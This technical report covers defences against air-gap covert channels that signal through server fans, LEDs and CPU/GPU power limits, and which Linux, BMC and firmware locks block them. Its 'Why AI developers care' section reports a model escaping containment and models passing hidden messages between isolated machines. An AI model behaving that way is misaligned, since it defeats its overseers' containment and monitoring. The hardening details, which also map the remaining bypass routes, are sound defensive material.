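# Restricting software control of fans, LEDs and power limits on servers

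## How software reaches a server's fans, lights and power limits

An air-gapped computer or cluster of computers has no network connection to the outside. Armed forces, banks and research laboratories use air gaps to protect their most sensitive data from remote attackers. A covert channel sends data through something not meant to carry it. Malware on an air-gapped server might, for instance, send data out by speeding up and slowing down a cooling fan in a pattern that a phone in the same room can record.

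One defence is to block the commands that software uses to set fans, indicator lights (LEDs) and power limits. How well this works depends on where a system can block them and on what an attacker can still do without them.

### Signalling across an air gap

*Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024), a survey of attacks on isolated networks, divides an attack into the successive stages of infiltration, data collection and exfiltration, which is the removal of the data. Infiltration has happened many times. The survey cites a count by the security company ESET of more than 17 malware families built for air-gapped networks, including Stuxnet and Agent.btz, which both came in on USB drives. Exfiltration is harder, and the fan, light and power channels in the survey come from research demonstrations rather than known thefts.

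These channels use a server's physical outputs, meaning anything the server emits or draws that someone outside it can observe. The relevant ones here are fan speed, lights and electrical power. Guri lists channels through processor and graphics card fans, through the lights on keyboards, routers, network cards and disk drives, and through electrical noise that a computer feeds back into the power line. Keyboard lights can carry hundreds of bits per second to a suitable optical sensor, and a camera on a drone can read some equipment lights from tens or hundreds of metres away.

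A defender can remove loudspeakers and wireless cards without much loss, but a server needs its fans and power supplies, and technicians need at least some of the lights to find a failed disk. That is why these outputs matter so much once the server is disconnected from the network. Removing the commands that control them is part of what Guri calls device hardening, which the survey criticizes for reducing what a computer can do. A computer with its audio disabled, for example, can no longer play sound. For fans the loss is smaller, since a server can still cool itself automatically when its software can no longer set their speed.

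### Why AI developers care

During 2026 OpenAI moved its most important training work towards this kind of isolation. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the arrangement. OpenAI now regards training frontier models, the most capable ones, without an internet connection as the responsible approach, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company rebuilt its research systems after a model escaped containment in July. A sandbox restricts what the model can access, a virtual machine separates its work from the physical computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

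Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.

AI models have already used covert channels inside these systems. In the July incident, according to 日本時事新聞, the model wrote files to an internal service for software packages and used it as a message board between agents that should have had no contact with one another. OpenAI later told its strongest models to attack the new containment. Kitson reported that some of them passed messages between isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing, and that the company then added systems to detect covert channels. Neither case involved a fan or a light, but both show that defenders of an AI cluster have to consider AI models as possible senders, as well as malware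 written by people.

Security guidance for AI clusters has begun to cover this problem too. IAPS, a policy institute, consulted 21 experts for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which lists covert channels, along with the main network and the management network, as routes for stealing a model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they make up the model itself. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes access to air-gapped networks and the use of leaked emanations among the attacks to expect.

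*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for facilities that must withstand the most capable state attackers, sets the most concrete requirements. It calls for an air-gapped network inside a windowless enclosure, with sound-dampening walls, shielding against radio signals, and power conditioning that keeps outsiders from reading the machines' activity off the supply line. An operator has to plan these perimeter measures years ahead. Refusing software commands to change fans, lights or power limits works on the server itself and may take only a configuration change, which makes it attractive to operators whose data centres are already built.

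### Three paths for a command

A typical server contains two computers. The host is the main one, with the processors, the operating system and, in an AI cluster, the GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the calculation). The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the same circuit board that runs the fans, power and sensors. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes the BMC as a service processor that works independently of the host's operating system. Administrators use it to remotely monitor a machine, switch it off and on, and repair it. It also collects readings of temperature, power draw and fan speed.

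A command can reach a physical output by three paths:

```
Driver path
  program on host -> driver -> device

Host-to-BMC path
  program on host -> local link -> BMC -> device

Management-network path
  remote machine -> management network -> BMC -> device
```

On the driver path, a program sends the host's operating system a request to change a setting, and a driver (software that handles one kind of device) passes the request to the hardware. For NVIDIA GPUs, programs usually use the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), a programming interface for reading a GPU's temperature and power draw and setting its power cap, the maximum watts it may use. The better-known command-line tool nvidia-smi calls NVML. Software can also change some lights and processor power settings through drivers.

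The host-to-BMC path also begins with a program on the host, but the request leaves the operating system and crosses a hardware link to the BMC, which acts on it. These requests usually use IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface), a standard set of commands that Intel and several server makers first published in 1998. IPMI includes a command for the lamp that helps technicians locate a server, but manufacturers mostly add their own commands for fan speeds. The local link, usually KCS (Keyboard Controller Style interface), requires no login.

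An administrator can control a server from another machine by logging in to its BMC over the management network, which data centres keep separate from the network that carries the servers' ordinary traffic. Engineers call this out-of-band management, as opposed to in-band management from the host's own operating system. The administrator sends IPMI commands or, on newer equipment, uses Redfish. Redfish, the successor to IPMI, uses structured requests over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that websites use, and covers fans, indicator lights and power limits. Commands do not pass through the host, so this path works even when the host has crashed or has no operating system installed.

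An air-gapped cluster normally keeps its management network inside the air gap, so an attacker with a foothold on any machine that can access that network may be able to reach the BMCs of all the other machines.

More than one path can control the same output. On many servers, software on the host can set a GPU's power cap through NVML, and the BMC can set a limit on the same GPU over its own connection. Blocking the NVML command in the operating system doesn't block the BMC, so a defender who wants to keep an output fixed has to find every path that controls it.

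### Five levels of access

The paths an attacker can use depend on the rights they have already gained. Guri notes that malware with high privileges can bypass software monitors on the machine it has infected, and any lock that the attacker has the authority to undo may fail in the same way. Five levels of attacker rights are enough to judge the locks. The right-hand column assumes a server with ordinary settings and no extra locks.

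| Level of access | What the holder can do | Paths normally open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job | Run programs on the processors and GPUs granted to it, without administrator rights | None for changing fans, lights or power limits |
| Host root | Administer the host's operating system: install software, open devices, change settings | Driver path and host-to-BMC path |
| Host kernel | Run code inside the kernel, the core of the operating system that enforces permissions | The same two, plus direct access to hardware registers |
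| Cluster operator | Schedule work on many servers, install and configure them through central software | Often those of host root on every server; the management-network path too if the software holds BMC passwords |
| BMC administrator | Control the BMC's accounts, fan policy, power limits and firmware | Management-network path |

Root and kernel access are separate here because Linux has a setting, kernel lockdown, that tries to stop root from loading new code into the kernel. Root can normally do this, so the two can look the same on many Linux machines. An attacker confined to root has to go through the kernel to reach the hardware, and the kernel can block the request.

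The cluster operator may be a person or a program. In the scheme Guo and Tomlinson use, the cluster-management software runs in a management zone, a group of machines that configure the computing servers, schedule jobs and keep the logs. Unlike someone with root on a single host, who can vary only that machine's output, an operator can start work on a thousand machines at once.

The levels of access do not rank strictly from weakest to strongest. A BMC administrator has no account in the host's operating system, and in that respect seems weaker than root. But Guo and Tomlinson note that a BMC can change the settings a server starts with, replace its firmware (the low-level software stored in the hardware) and control how it boots. Anyone who controls what a server boots can usually become root on it after a restart. However, a restart is easy to notice on a busy cluster and leaves traces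 that a change of fan speed might not.

### Direct and indirect control

An attacker with none of these paths can still change a server's outputs by running work. This is indirect control, as opposed to direct control, which uses a command made for the purpose, such as one that sets a fan speed. For example, a demanding calculation makes a GPU draw more power and give off more heat, and the BMC speeds up the fans as the temperature rises. If the work sends data to other machines, the activity lights on the network ports also flicker.

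Locks block only direct control. An operator can refuse every request to set a fan speed, but it still has to cool hot chips, and a cluster exists to run the demanding calculations that heat them. So the ordinary job level is not harmless, even though the table shows no path for it. Guo and Tomlinson list malicious power and thermal attacks among the risks of letting several customers share one AI data centre. They treat these as dangers to the facility or to other customers, but the attacks use the same means, a workload chosen for its physical effects.

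Direct control still has value to an attacker. A command can set a fan to a chosen speed whatever the temperature, and it can blink a light that no workload affects. Controlling a fan indirectly, through the workload, would probably produce a slower and noisier signal, because heat builds up and drains away slowly and other jobs on the same machine blur the pattern. Fansmitter, the best-known demonstration of a fan channel, set its fan speeds directly. There is much less reason to expect a slow, noisy signal from power draw, since it follows the workload almost at once and a power cap only sets a ceiling on it.

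### Two yardsticks

Whether a slow channel matters depends on how much data the attacker wants to send. The benchmarks here are a 256-bit encryption key and a 1-terabyte file of model weights. IAPS describes the weights of frontier models as terabyte-scale, so 1 terabyte is the right order of magnitude.

Sending *n* bits at *r* bits per second takes *t* = *n* / *r* seconds. At one bit per second, the 256-bit key takes 256 seconds, a little over four minutes. The terabyte of weights is 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and takes roughly 253,500 years at the same rate.

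| Bit rate | 256-bit key | 1 terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per minute | 4 hours 16 minutes | 15 million years |
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 253,500 years |
| 10 bits per second | 26 seconds | 25,350 years |
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 2,535 years |
| 1,000 bits per second | 0.26 seconds | 254 years |
| 1 million bits per second | under a thousandth of a second | 93 days |

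These times assume that every bit arrives correctly. A real channel uses part of its capacity for repeats and error correction, so real transfers take longer.

A channel would need to carry about 254,000 bits per second to move the weights within a year. Thiergart and colleagues use hardware to cap outbound network traffic at a rate that would make stealing the model impractically slow, even if nobody noticed the theft. They add that the cap assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A key is far smaller than most legitimate outputs, so such a cap would not stop it from leaving.

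The key is also a realistic target. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes an attacker who copies a model's encrypted backup from a less protected system and then needs only the key from the main server to open it. The terabyte of data leaves by another route, so the covert channel has to carry only 256 bits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for monitoring everything that enters or leaves an AI cluster, describes trying to stop every single bit from escaping as probably futile. Its concern about very slow channels is that a cluster might secretly do a large computation and send out only a short result.

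How much leakage to tolerate therefore depends on the secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that defences can be much cheaper if they allow low leakage rates, because a few thousand bits per second are useless for synchronised training of one model across separate sites. Allowing such rates makes sense for preventing covert training, but not for protecting a key, which could leak in about a quarter of a second at 1,000 bits per second.

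A cluster operator could try to raise the rate by signalling from many servers at once. If a thousand servers each signalled at 10 bits per second, and a receiver could tell them all apart, the combined rate would be 10,000 bits per second, and sending the weights would still take 25 years.

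## Operating-system permissions on fan, LED and processor power controls

Linux drivers present most hardware settings as files in a directory tree at /sys, called sysfs. When a program reads one of these files, a driver fetches a value from the hardware, and when a program writes to one, the driver changes the setting. Locking a fan, an LED or a processor's power limit on the host therefore mostly means restricting who can write to the corresponding files.

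By default, root can write to the fan, LED and processor power controls, and ordinary users can't. Container access is less obvious. A container is a group of processes that shares the host's kernel but has its own restricted view of files, devices and network connections. AI clusters commonly run their jobs in containers. Container software such as Docker and Podman offers a privileged mode that removes most of these restrictions.

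| Control | Who can use it by default | Ordinary container | Privileged container started by root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan files (hwmon) | Root | Can read, can't write | Can write |
| Light files (LED class) | Root | Can read, can't write | Can write |
| Drive-locate tool (ledctl) | Root | Doesn't work | Works |
| Network-port identify | Root | Doesn't work | Works only if it also gets the host's network |
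| Processor power limits (powercap) | Root | Hidden by Docker since late 2023 | Can read and write |

### Fans

Linux groups fan controls with temperature and voltage sensors in a family of drivers called hwmon, short for hardware monitoring. Linux kernel documentation describes one file that sets fan speed with a number from 0 to 255, where 255 is the maximum, and another that selects full-speed, manual or automatic control.

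A rule that protected only those two files would leave other ways to change a fan's speed. Depending on the chip, root can also set a target in revolutions per minute, change the curve that ties fan speed to temperature, choose which sensors the curve follows, or add an offset to a temperature reading. Denying writes to all the hwmon files is safer than protecting only some of them. These files may also include a power cap, which appears only where the hardware enforces it.

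On many servers the fan-control files don't exist, because the fans connect to the BMC and the host has no driver for them. Root then has to control the fans through the host-to-BMC path, and permissions on hwmon files don't affect that path.

### Lights

Linux puts general-purpose lights in its LED class. According to the Linux kernel documentation, each light has a brightness file, which for most lights has only on and off settings, and a trigger file, which connects the light to a source of kernel events. Root can use these files to switch a light on or off and to change what it responds to.

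The LEDs beside disk drives are harder to lock because several interfaces control them. Technicians use ledctl to light the LED beside a drive they want to replace. The tool needs root, according to ManKier's copy of its manual page, *ledctl*, and uses different protocols for SAS, SATA and PCIe drives. Deleting ledctl adds little protection because root can reinstall it or use the underlying interfaces directly.

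Since Linux 6.12, the lamps of some PCIe drive bays have also appeared as LED class files. Tkaczyk (2024), who submitted the feature, notes that software can turn an indication such as "locate" on or off but cannot control the lamp directly, so the enclosure determines what colour or blink the technician sees. Cheng's *PCI/NPEM* fixed a bug with these files that appeared on recent hardware, an Arm machine with an NVIDIA ConnectX-8 network adapter. Some slots also have a file called "attention". According to the 2025 patch *PCI: Introduce Cray ClusterStor E1000 NVMe slot LED driver*, several drivers let software use this file to turn the slot's lamp on or off or make it blink.

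The ethtool command can make a network port's light blink so that a technician behind the rack can find the right cable. The command sends its request to the network driver without writing to any file in /sys, so making /sys read-only doesn't stop it. Linux instead requires the network administration capability, one of the units into which it divides root's powers.

Privileged containers have that capability, unlike ordinary ones, but Red Hat's Daniel Walsh explains that even they keep a view of the network separate from the host's. The host's physical ports aren't visible inside them unless whoever starts them also gives them the host's network, as operators sometimes do for training jobs that need fast connections.

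### Processor power limits

Intel's processors limit their own power draw with a feature called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit). Linux exposes it through a set of files called powercap, which the kernel documentation describes in *Power Capping Framework*. For each processor package (the whole chip in its socket), root can write to these files to set a limit in microwatts, set the time over which the processor averages its power, and turn the control on or off. A package can have long-term, short-term and peak limits, and some parts of the chip have limits of their own.

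On AMD processors, the Linux RAPL driver can read energy use but cannot set a power limit. Software sets the power limit of an AMD server processor through a separate device, the Host System Management Port, whose driver lets only root send commands that change settings.

Some supercomputing centres deliberately loosen these defaults. The msr-safe driver, described in Variorum's *Intel Overview*, can open a chosen list of processor registers to users without root. If the list includes the power-limit register, an ordinary job can change the cap, so a defender should check for msr-safe before relying on the table above.

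Permissions on RAPL became stricter after researchers published an attack called PLATYPUS in 2020, but that attack only read the energy counters, which any Linux user could read at the time. By measuring how much energy a processor used while it encrypted data, an attacker could work out secret keys, and could also find where the kernel sat in memory. OSV's *GHSA-jq35-85cj-fj4p* (2023), a security advisory for Docker, records that Intel responded by making the readings coarser and that Linux 5.10 restricted them to root.

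Neither change protected containers well. A process running as root in a container also counts as root on the host unless the operator has enabled user namespaces. The attack needed only read access, so in October 2023 Docker hid the powercap directory from ordinary containers. Ordinary users could never set power limits, so none of these changes took that ability away from them.

### Inside a container

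An ordinary container can't write to fan, light or power files because the container software mounts /sys read-only. Walsh adds that on systems with SELinux, a Linux security system that labels every process and file, a container's processes can write only to files labelled for containers. AppArmor, which works by file path, provides similar protection. containerd, the program that runs containers underneath Docker, has a default AppArmor profile that denies writes to nearly everything in /sys and all access to powercap. The profile also forbids mounting, so a process can't mount /sys again with write access.

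These protections cover only the paths that their developers thought of. Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-10892* (2018) describes a small example, a flaw in Docker's defaults that left the directory /proc/acpi open. An attacker in an ordinary container could use it to turn Bluetooth on or off and to brighten the host's keyboard backlight, which the container should not have been able to control.

Privileged mode removes the read-only mount, exposes the hidden directories, and lifts the SELinux confinement and the limits on capabilities. A privileged container started by root can therefore write to fan, LED and power files almost as freely as a program on the host. Podman can also run containers for an ordinary user without root, but the privileged option then grants no rights beyond that user's own. The files in /sys still belong to root, so the kernel denies the write.

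An operator who wants to prevent jobs from using these controls should therefore refuse privileged containers, or allow them only for a few trusted services. The cluster-management software is responsible for enforcing that rule across the cluster.

### File permissions and security policies

Taking control away from root on the host is harder. Changing a file's permissions hardly helps, because root can ignore them or change them back. Permissions on files in /sys also return to their defaults when the machine restarts or the driver reloads. Permissions are useful against ordinary users, who usually have no write access anyway.

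SELinux and AppArmor are stronger because they can confine a process even when it runs as root. A defender could, for example, allow a monitoring service to read temperatures but not set fan speeds, and an attacker who took over that service would be under the same restriction. The entries in /sys/class/hwmon are links to other locations in /sys, so an AppArmor rule has to name the real path. ethtool requests and commands to disk enclosures need separate rules because they don't go through /sys.

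An attacker with an unconfined root account can load a new policy or turn enforcement off. SELinux has a setting that blocks further policy changes until a restart, which helps against an attacker who gets in after it takes effect. But the kernel enforces all these policies, so they fail if the attacker can run code inside the kernel.

### Leaving out the driver

If the kernel has no driver for a fan chip, there is no fan file to write to. An operator can compile the kernel without the driver or, if the driver is a module (kernel code that Linux loads when needed), leave it off the machine. The hwmon drivers that set fan speeds often read temperatures too, so the host loses those readings, although the BMC usually still has its own sensors.

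A missing driver alone doesn't stop root for long. Root can copy the module back, write a new one, or start a different kernel that includes the driver. It can also skip the driver and use one of Linux's raw interfaces to memory, input-output ports or processor registers.

Secure Boot and signed kernel modules close some of these routes. With Secure Boot, the server's firmware starts only software that carries a trusted signature. The kernel can then require a signature on every module, which stops root from loading a home-made fan driver.

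However, Linux distributions sign their own fan drivers. If an operator uses a standard kernel and only deletes the module, root can get the same module from the distribution's package and load it, because its signature is valid. To keep the driver out, the operator needs to build its own kernel, sign only the modules it wants and trust only its own key. A simpler alternative is the Linux setting kernel.modules_disabled. Once root turns it on, no more modules can be loaded until the next restart, and even root can't turn it off. It has to be turned on before an attacker can load anything, and it also stops administrators from adding legitimate drivers.

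### What kernel lockdown blocks

Kernel lockdown, part of Linux since version 5.4, also blocks access to the raw interfaces. Its manual page, *kernel_lockdown(7)*, lists the restrictions and describes the feature's purpose as preventing unauthorized changes to the running kernel and protecting secrets in its memory.

| What lockdown blocks or restricts | Why it matters for fans, lights and power |
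|---|---|
| Device files for raw memory and input-output ports; the x86 ioperm and iopl calls | Root could use them to drive a fan chip without a driver |
| Direct access to PCI devices' memory regions | Root could use it to control a device behind its driver's back |
| Changing x86 model-specific registers (MSRs) | Intel's package power limit is one of these registers |
| Overriding ACPI tables, custom ACPI methods, ACPI error injection, setting the ACPI root address | ACPI, the firmware's interface to the operating system, can control hardware |
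| Module parameters that give a driver hardware settings | They could point a driver at the wrong hardware |
| The debugfs directory | Some drivers put hardware controls there |
| Unsigned modules and unsigned replacement kernels, unless Linux's file-integrity system vouches for them | Either could bring back a missing driver |
| Kernel probes and BPF, two ways to run small programs in the kernel | They could expose or alter the kernel |
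| Unencrypted hibernation | It would leave a copy of the kernel on disk |
| Certain console and serial-port settings; replacing the data that describes a PC card | Little relevance to servers |

Under Linux kernel lockdown, particular parts of the kernel check whether an operation is still allowed. The kernel source code gives each check a named reason, such as "unsigned module loading" or "raw MSR access". None of these reasons covers ordinary writes to a driver's settings files, including hwmon, LED class and powercap files.

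Lockdown is meant to stop programs from changing the kernel or reading its secrets, and setting a fan to half speed through its proper driver does neither. Turning on lockdown alone therefore leaves root's normal fan, LED and power controls unchanged.

Intel's power limit is the clearest example. Two ways lead to the same register, and lockdown closes only one.

```
Raw access:  root -> MSR device file -> register              blocked
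Powercap:    root -> powercap file -> RAPL driver -> register  still open
```

An operator can safely check on its own servers whether lockdown blocks changes to a fan or power file by writing the file's current value back to it with lockdown on. If lockdown refuses the write, the kernel logs a message that begins with "Lockdown:" and names the program and the restricted feature.

Lockdown is still worth having, because it makes a missing driver much harder for root to replace or bypass. The driver does have to be missing, since lockdown doesn't stop root from using the controls of a driver that is present. Even together, the two measures leave some gaps. Many sensor and fan chips are attached to a simple internal connection called I2C, and Linux has a general driver that lets root send commands to anything on it. Lockdown doesn't cover that driver, so the operator has to leave it out too.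 Lockdown also doesn't cover ethtool's port-identify request or the commands that ledctl sends to SAS enclosures, and an operator can hardly remove the drivers for the server's network cards and disks.

According to the manual page, lockdown turns on automatically when a machine starts with Secure Boot, but distributions have usually added this behavior themselves, so an operator that compiles its own kernel should check that lockdown is on. According to the same page, "lockdown" must also be among the security modules that Linux loads, which a start-up option controls. Root can often edit the start-up options and restart the machine, so a careful operator signs the options along with the kernel.

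### The lock bit in Intel's processors

The measures so far depend on the kernel to reject a request, but Intel's power-limit register has a lock in the processor itself. The lock is bit 63, the highest bit of the 64-bit register. Once it is set, the processor ignores all writes to the register until the next reset, according to the chapter *Power and Thermal Management* in Intel's manual.

The register contains two power limits, a switch to enable each, their time windows and their clamping settings, which let the processor run slower than the operating system requested to stay under the limit. Elsewhere the manual uses the looser wording "power limit settings" for what becomes fixed. In the Intel forum thread *Disabling RAPL*, John McCalpin found it unclear exactly which fields that includes. The description of the bit itself is more definite because it refers to all writes to the register.

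Any software that can write to the register can set the bit, including the kernel, or root through the raw register interface when lockdown is off. A server's firmware often sets it before the operating system starts. Sridutt found both processors already locked on a server with a Dell BIOS and Xeon E5-2650 v3 chips, and jk123 also found the bit set at boot. Both wanted to lower their power limits and asked Intel how to avoid the lock. Other owners have failed to clear the bit as root, even with a modified kernel driver.

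So some servers already have this protection without their owners having asked for it. The operator can check by reading the register. Reading the value back after a test write also helps, because a write to a locked register may fail without an error message.

The lock does not cover all of a processor's power controls. Memory has a separate limit with its own lock, and so do individual parts of the chip on some models. Linux kernel source code also defines a register for a platform-wide limit. Intel's datasheet for its 12th-generation Core desktop and laptop processors shows a second copy of the package limit that software reaches through memory. This copy has its own lock bit, which is off by default. A server operator should ask whether its processors have a similar second copy, and whether the BMC can set a limit over its own connection.

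Root can also lower a processor's power draw without changing any power limit. The powercap files include idle injection, which forces the processor to sit idle part of the time, and Linux also lets root cap the processor's clock speed. Both are forms of direct control, and Intel's lock bit affects neither. An operator who locks the power-limit register to restrict an attacker with root therefore has to remove the drivers for idle injection and clock-speed caps separately.

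Locking the register also prevents operators from lowering power limits from the host. Some data centres lower these limits when electricity is short or a room gets too hot.

The bit is specific to Intel, so operators of AMD or Arm servers shouldn't assume that their processors have an equivalent. They need to ask the manufacturer whether firmware can lock a power limit until the next reset, and then test that the lock holds.

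### Root, the kernel and restarts

The locks differ most in who can undo them. Some are settings that root can change back. Others depend on the kernel, so they can stop root but not an attacker who controls the kernel. Only the processor's own lock can stop both.

| Lock | Holds against host root? | Holds against a compromised kernel? |
|---|---|---|
| File permissions | No | No |
| Ordinary container restrictions | No, they apply only inside the container | No |
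| SELinux or AppArmor | Only if root can't change the policy | No |
| Missing driver alone | No | No |
| Missing driver, operator-signed modules, Secure Boot and lockdown | Mostly, apart from gaps such as I2C | No |
| Lockdown alone | No, ordinary fan, light and power files still work | No |
| Intel's lock bit, set by firmware | Yes, for that register | Yes, for that register, until reset |

All of these restrictions also need to hold after a restart. A restart clears Intel's lock bit, so something must set it again. If a start-up script in the operating system does this, root can edit the script and restart to leave the register unlocked, but if the firmware does it, the register is locked before any of the attacker's software runs. Root may still be able to change firmware settings from the host on some servers, so the operator should protect those settings with a password and check after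 each restart that the bit is set.

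## GPU power limits: who may set them and which limit applies

A defender can lock a fan chip by leaving its driver off the machine, but can't lock a GPU's power limit this way, because the GPU needs the same driver to run calculations. GPUs also use more power than any other type of component in most AI servers. The eight GPUs in an NVIDIA DGX B200 can draw up to 1,000 watts each, so changing their limits can change the server's power draw by thousands of watts.

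### What root can change

NVIDIA's driver lets root change several settings that affect a GPU's power, heat or noise. Programs change them by calling the NVML functions described in NVIDIA's *Device Commands*, and administrators mostly use the matching nvidia-smi options.

| Setting | What root can do | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Power limit | Set a maximum in watts, within the GPU's allowed range | Nearly all data-centre GPUs since 2012 |
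| Clock speeds | Hold the GPU or memory clock within a chosen range | GPU clock since the Volta generation (2017), memory clock since Ampere (2020) |
| Target temperature | Choose the temperature the GPU tries to hold | GPUs that support it |
| Workload power profiles | Choose a preset that suits one type of work | Recent data-centre GPUs |
| Power smoothing | Choose a preset that softens sudden changes in power draw | Blackwell (2024) and newer |
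| Fan speed | Set 0 to 100 percent of maximum, through NVML only | Cards with their own fans |
| Enclosure light | Switch it between green and amber | Old S-class Tesla enclosures |

The fan functions matter little on AI servers. The GPU modules in a server like the DGX B200 have no fans, so the fans in the server's case, which the BMC controls, cool them. NVML returns an error if a program tries to set a fan that doesn't exist. On a workstation card, the function that sets fan speed works, but it switches off automatic fan control, and NVIDIA warns that a speed set too low can burn the GPU.

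Some NVIDIA modules combine a GPU and a CPU. According to NVIDIA's nvidia-smi manual, root can set a power limit for the GPU alone or for the whole module. A defender who has locked the CPU's power limit on such a machine should check that setting the module limit can't change it.

A power limit set through NVML is lost when the server restarts or the driver unloads. Administrators often turn on persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded when no program is using the GPU, and reapply the limit with a start-up script. These steps keep the limit in place during normal operation, but root can change the limit or edit the script at any time.

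Deleting nvidia-smi, like deleting ledctl, adds little protection, because root can also call NVML from another program or use NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which sets power limits, clock speeds and power profiles for groups of GPUs.

SELinux and AppArmor are also less useful for GPU power limits than for fans, which have their own files. NVML sends power requests through the same device files that ordinary GPU jobs use, and the Linux driver reads the specific command from a data structure that these policies don't inspect. A policy can deny a program all access to the GPU, but it can't easily allow calculations while forbidding power changes.

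Linux capabilities are a better way to restrict who can set a GPU's power limit. NVIDIA's driver treats a program as an administrator only if it has CAP_SYS_ADMIN, the broad system-administration capability. Ordinary containers lack it even when their processes run as root, so they can use a GPU but cannot set its power limit. Privileged containers have it and can normally set the limit.

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its Linux kernel driver, so an operator could in principle build a version that rejects power-limit requests from everyone. Secure Boot, kernel lockdown and modules signed by the operator would make it hard for root to replace that version with the standard one. The operator would have to maintain the change through every driver update.

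### What an ordinary user can change

On current hardware, an ordinary user can change almost none of a GPU's power and clock settings. NVML returns a permission error when a program without administrator rights tries to set a power limit, lock a clock or choose a power-smoothing preset. The documented exception is auto-boost, a feature of older GPUs that raises the clock speed when temperature allows. By default, any user can turn it on or off as long as persistence mode is on. GPUs since the Pascal generation of 2016 control boosting through another setting, so the exception shouldn't matter on a modern AI server.

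Root can open some calls to ordinary users with a function named nvmlDeviceSetAPIRestriction, and can close them again with the same function. The change lasts only until the driver unloads. NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.RestrictedAPI* lists everything the function covers:

- setting and resetting application clocks, the clock speeds a GPU uses while running programs, which NVIDIA now treats as obsolete
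- turning auto-boost on or off

The list doesn't include the power limit, fan speeds or the newer commands for locking clocks. So root can't use this function to let every user set the power limit. A defender also can't use it to stop root from setting the limit, because it only changes what ordinary users may do.

The function may not work at all on recent GPUs. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Using NVML API on HPC cluster without root access*, a user wanted to vary clock speeds on a shared cluster to save energy. The call failed with "Not Supported" on an RTX A4000 and on a machine with four A100s, even with root rights. This is weak evidence because the user suspected a mistake in the test program, but NVML does return that error when a GPU lacks the feature.

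A computing centre that wants its users to adjust GPU power therefore needs another method, such as letting them run nvidia-smi as root through sudo or providing a service with root rights that changes the limit for them. Either one gives an ordinary job some direct control over power, as msr-safe can on Intel processors, so a defender should check for such arrangements before assuming that jobs can't change the limit.

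NVIDIA has built finer permissions for its driver's performance counters, which record in detail what a GPU is doing. NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* explains how, from driver version R610, an administrator can let a particular user or group read them. NVIDIA had restricted these counters to administrators after researchers showed in 2018 that they could leak information about other programs. The new permissions cover only profiling and tracing, and root always keeps access.

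### The lowest limit applies

A GPU can receive power limits from more than one place. According to NVIDIA's *Managing Power Capping*, part of the guide to the DGX B200, there are three:

- the GPU's own firmware (VBIOS), which defines the highest possible limit
- nvidia-smi on the host
- SMBPBI, a separate channel through which the BMC reads and sets the GPU's limits

A small controller inside the GPU compares them and applies the most conservative, which means the lowest:

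```
limit in force = min(firmware limit, host limit, BMC limit)
```

An older NVIDIA document, the *dcgmDevicePowerLimits_v1 Struct Reference*, similarly distinguishes the power limit set on a device from the one the driver enforces after accounting for all limiters.

The DGX B200 guide's sample output shows a GPU with an allowed range of 200 to 1,000 watts and a default limit of 700. These examples use that range:

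| Firmware limit | Host limit | BMC limit | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 W | 700 W | 1,000 W | 700 W |
| 1,000 W | 700 W | 600 W | 600 W |
| 1,000 W | 1,000 W | 600 W | 600 W |
| 1,000 W | 300 W | 600 W | 300 W |

In the second and third rows, the BMC has set a limit of 600 watts, and the effective limit stays there when root raises the host limit from 700 to 1,000 watts. In the last row, root lowers the limit to 300 watts, and the BMC's setting does not prevent this. Root can therefore set the effective limit anywhere between the GPU's minimum and the BMC's cap.

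Lowering the cap narrows this range. If the BMC sets a cap of *B* watts and the GPU's minimum limit is 200 watts, root can vary the limit on each GPU over a range of *B* − 200 watts.

| BMC cap per GPU | Range left to root, one GPU | Range left to root, eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 W | 800 W | 6,400 W |
| 700 W | 500 W | 4,000 W |
| 400 W | 200 W | 1,600 W |
| 200 W | 0 W | 0 W |

Only a cap at the minimum stops root from changing the limit at all, but it leaves each GPU with a fifth of its maximum power. Few operators would accept that for a machine they bought to train AI models.

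These figures are for the power limit, and a GPU's actual power draw may change by less. The sample GPU was using about 64 watts, so any limit in the allowed range would have left its draw unchanged. An attacker can change the draw through the limit only if the GPU is already working hard enough to reach the limit.

Root can also bring a busy GPU's power draw below 200 watts, whatever its power limit, by locking its clock at a low speed. As with Intel's lock bit, a lock on GPU power has to cover the clock commands too.

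### Caps on the whole server

The DGX B200's BMC can also cap the power of the whole server. In NVIDIA's example, a cap of 6,000 watts lowers each GPU's limit from 700 watts to 562. NVIDIA doesn't give the formula, but the result fits a rule that reserves three quarters of the budget for the eight GPUs:

```
0.75 x 6,000 W / 8 GPUs = 562.5 W per GPU
```

So one command to the BMC can change the limits of all eight GPUs at once, and a defender who relies on the BMC's ceiling has to know who can send it. NVIDIA's sample IPMI commands for the server cap contain no network address or password, which normally means an administrator runs them on the host and they reach the BMC over the local link. If so, host root can raise the ceiling as well as move the limit beneath it, unless the operator restricts that link. Anyone whose BMC account has a suitable Redfish role can also set the cap over the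 management network. The newer DGX B300 supports this too, according to NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*.

The BMC can help an operator notice changes to a GPU's power limit even where it can't prevent them. Its Redfish interface reports each GPU's current limit and power draw. An operator who knows the intended limit can poll the current one from outside the host and raise an alarm if it changes unexpectedly. Polling could miss a change that someone with root access reverses between two readings.

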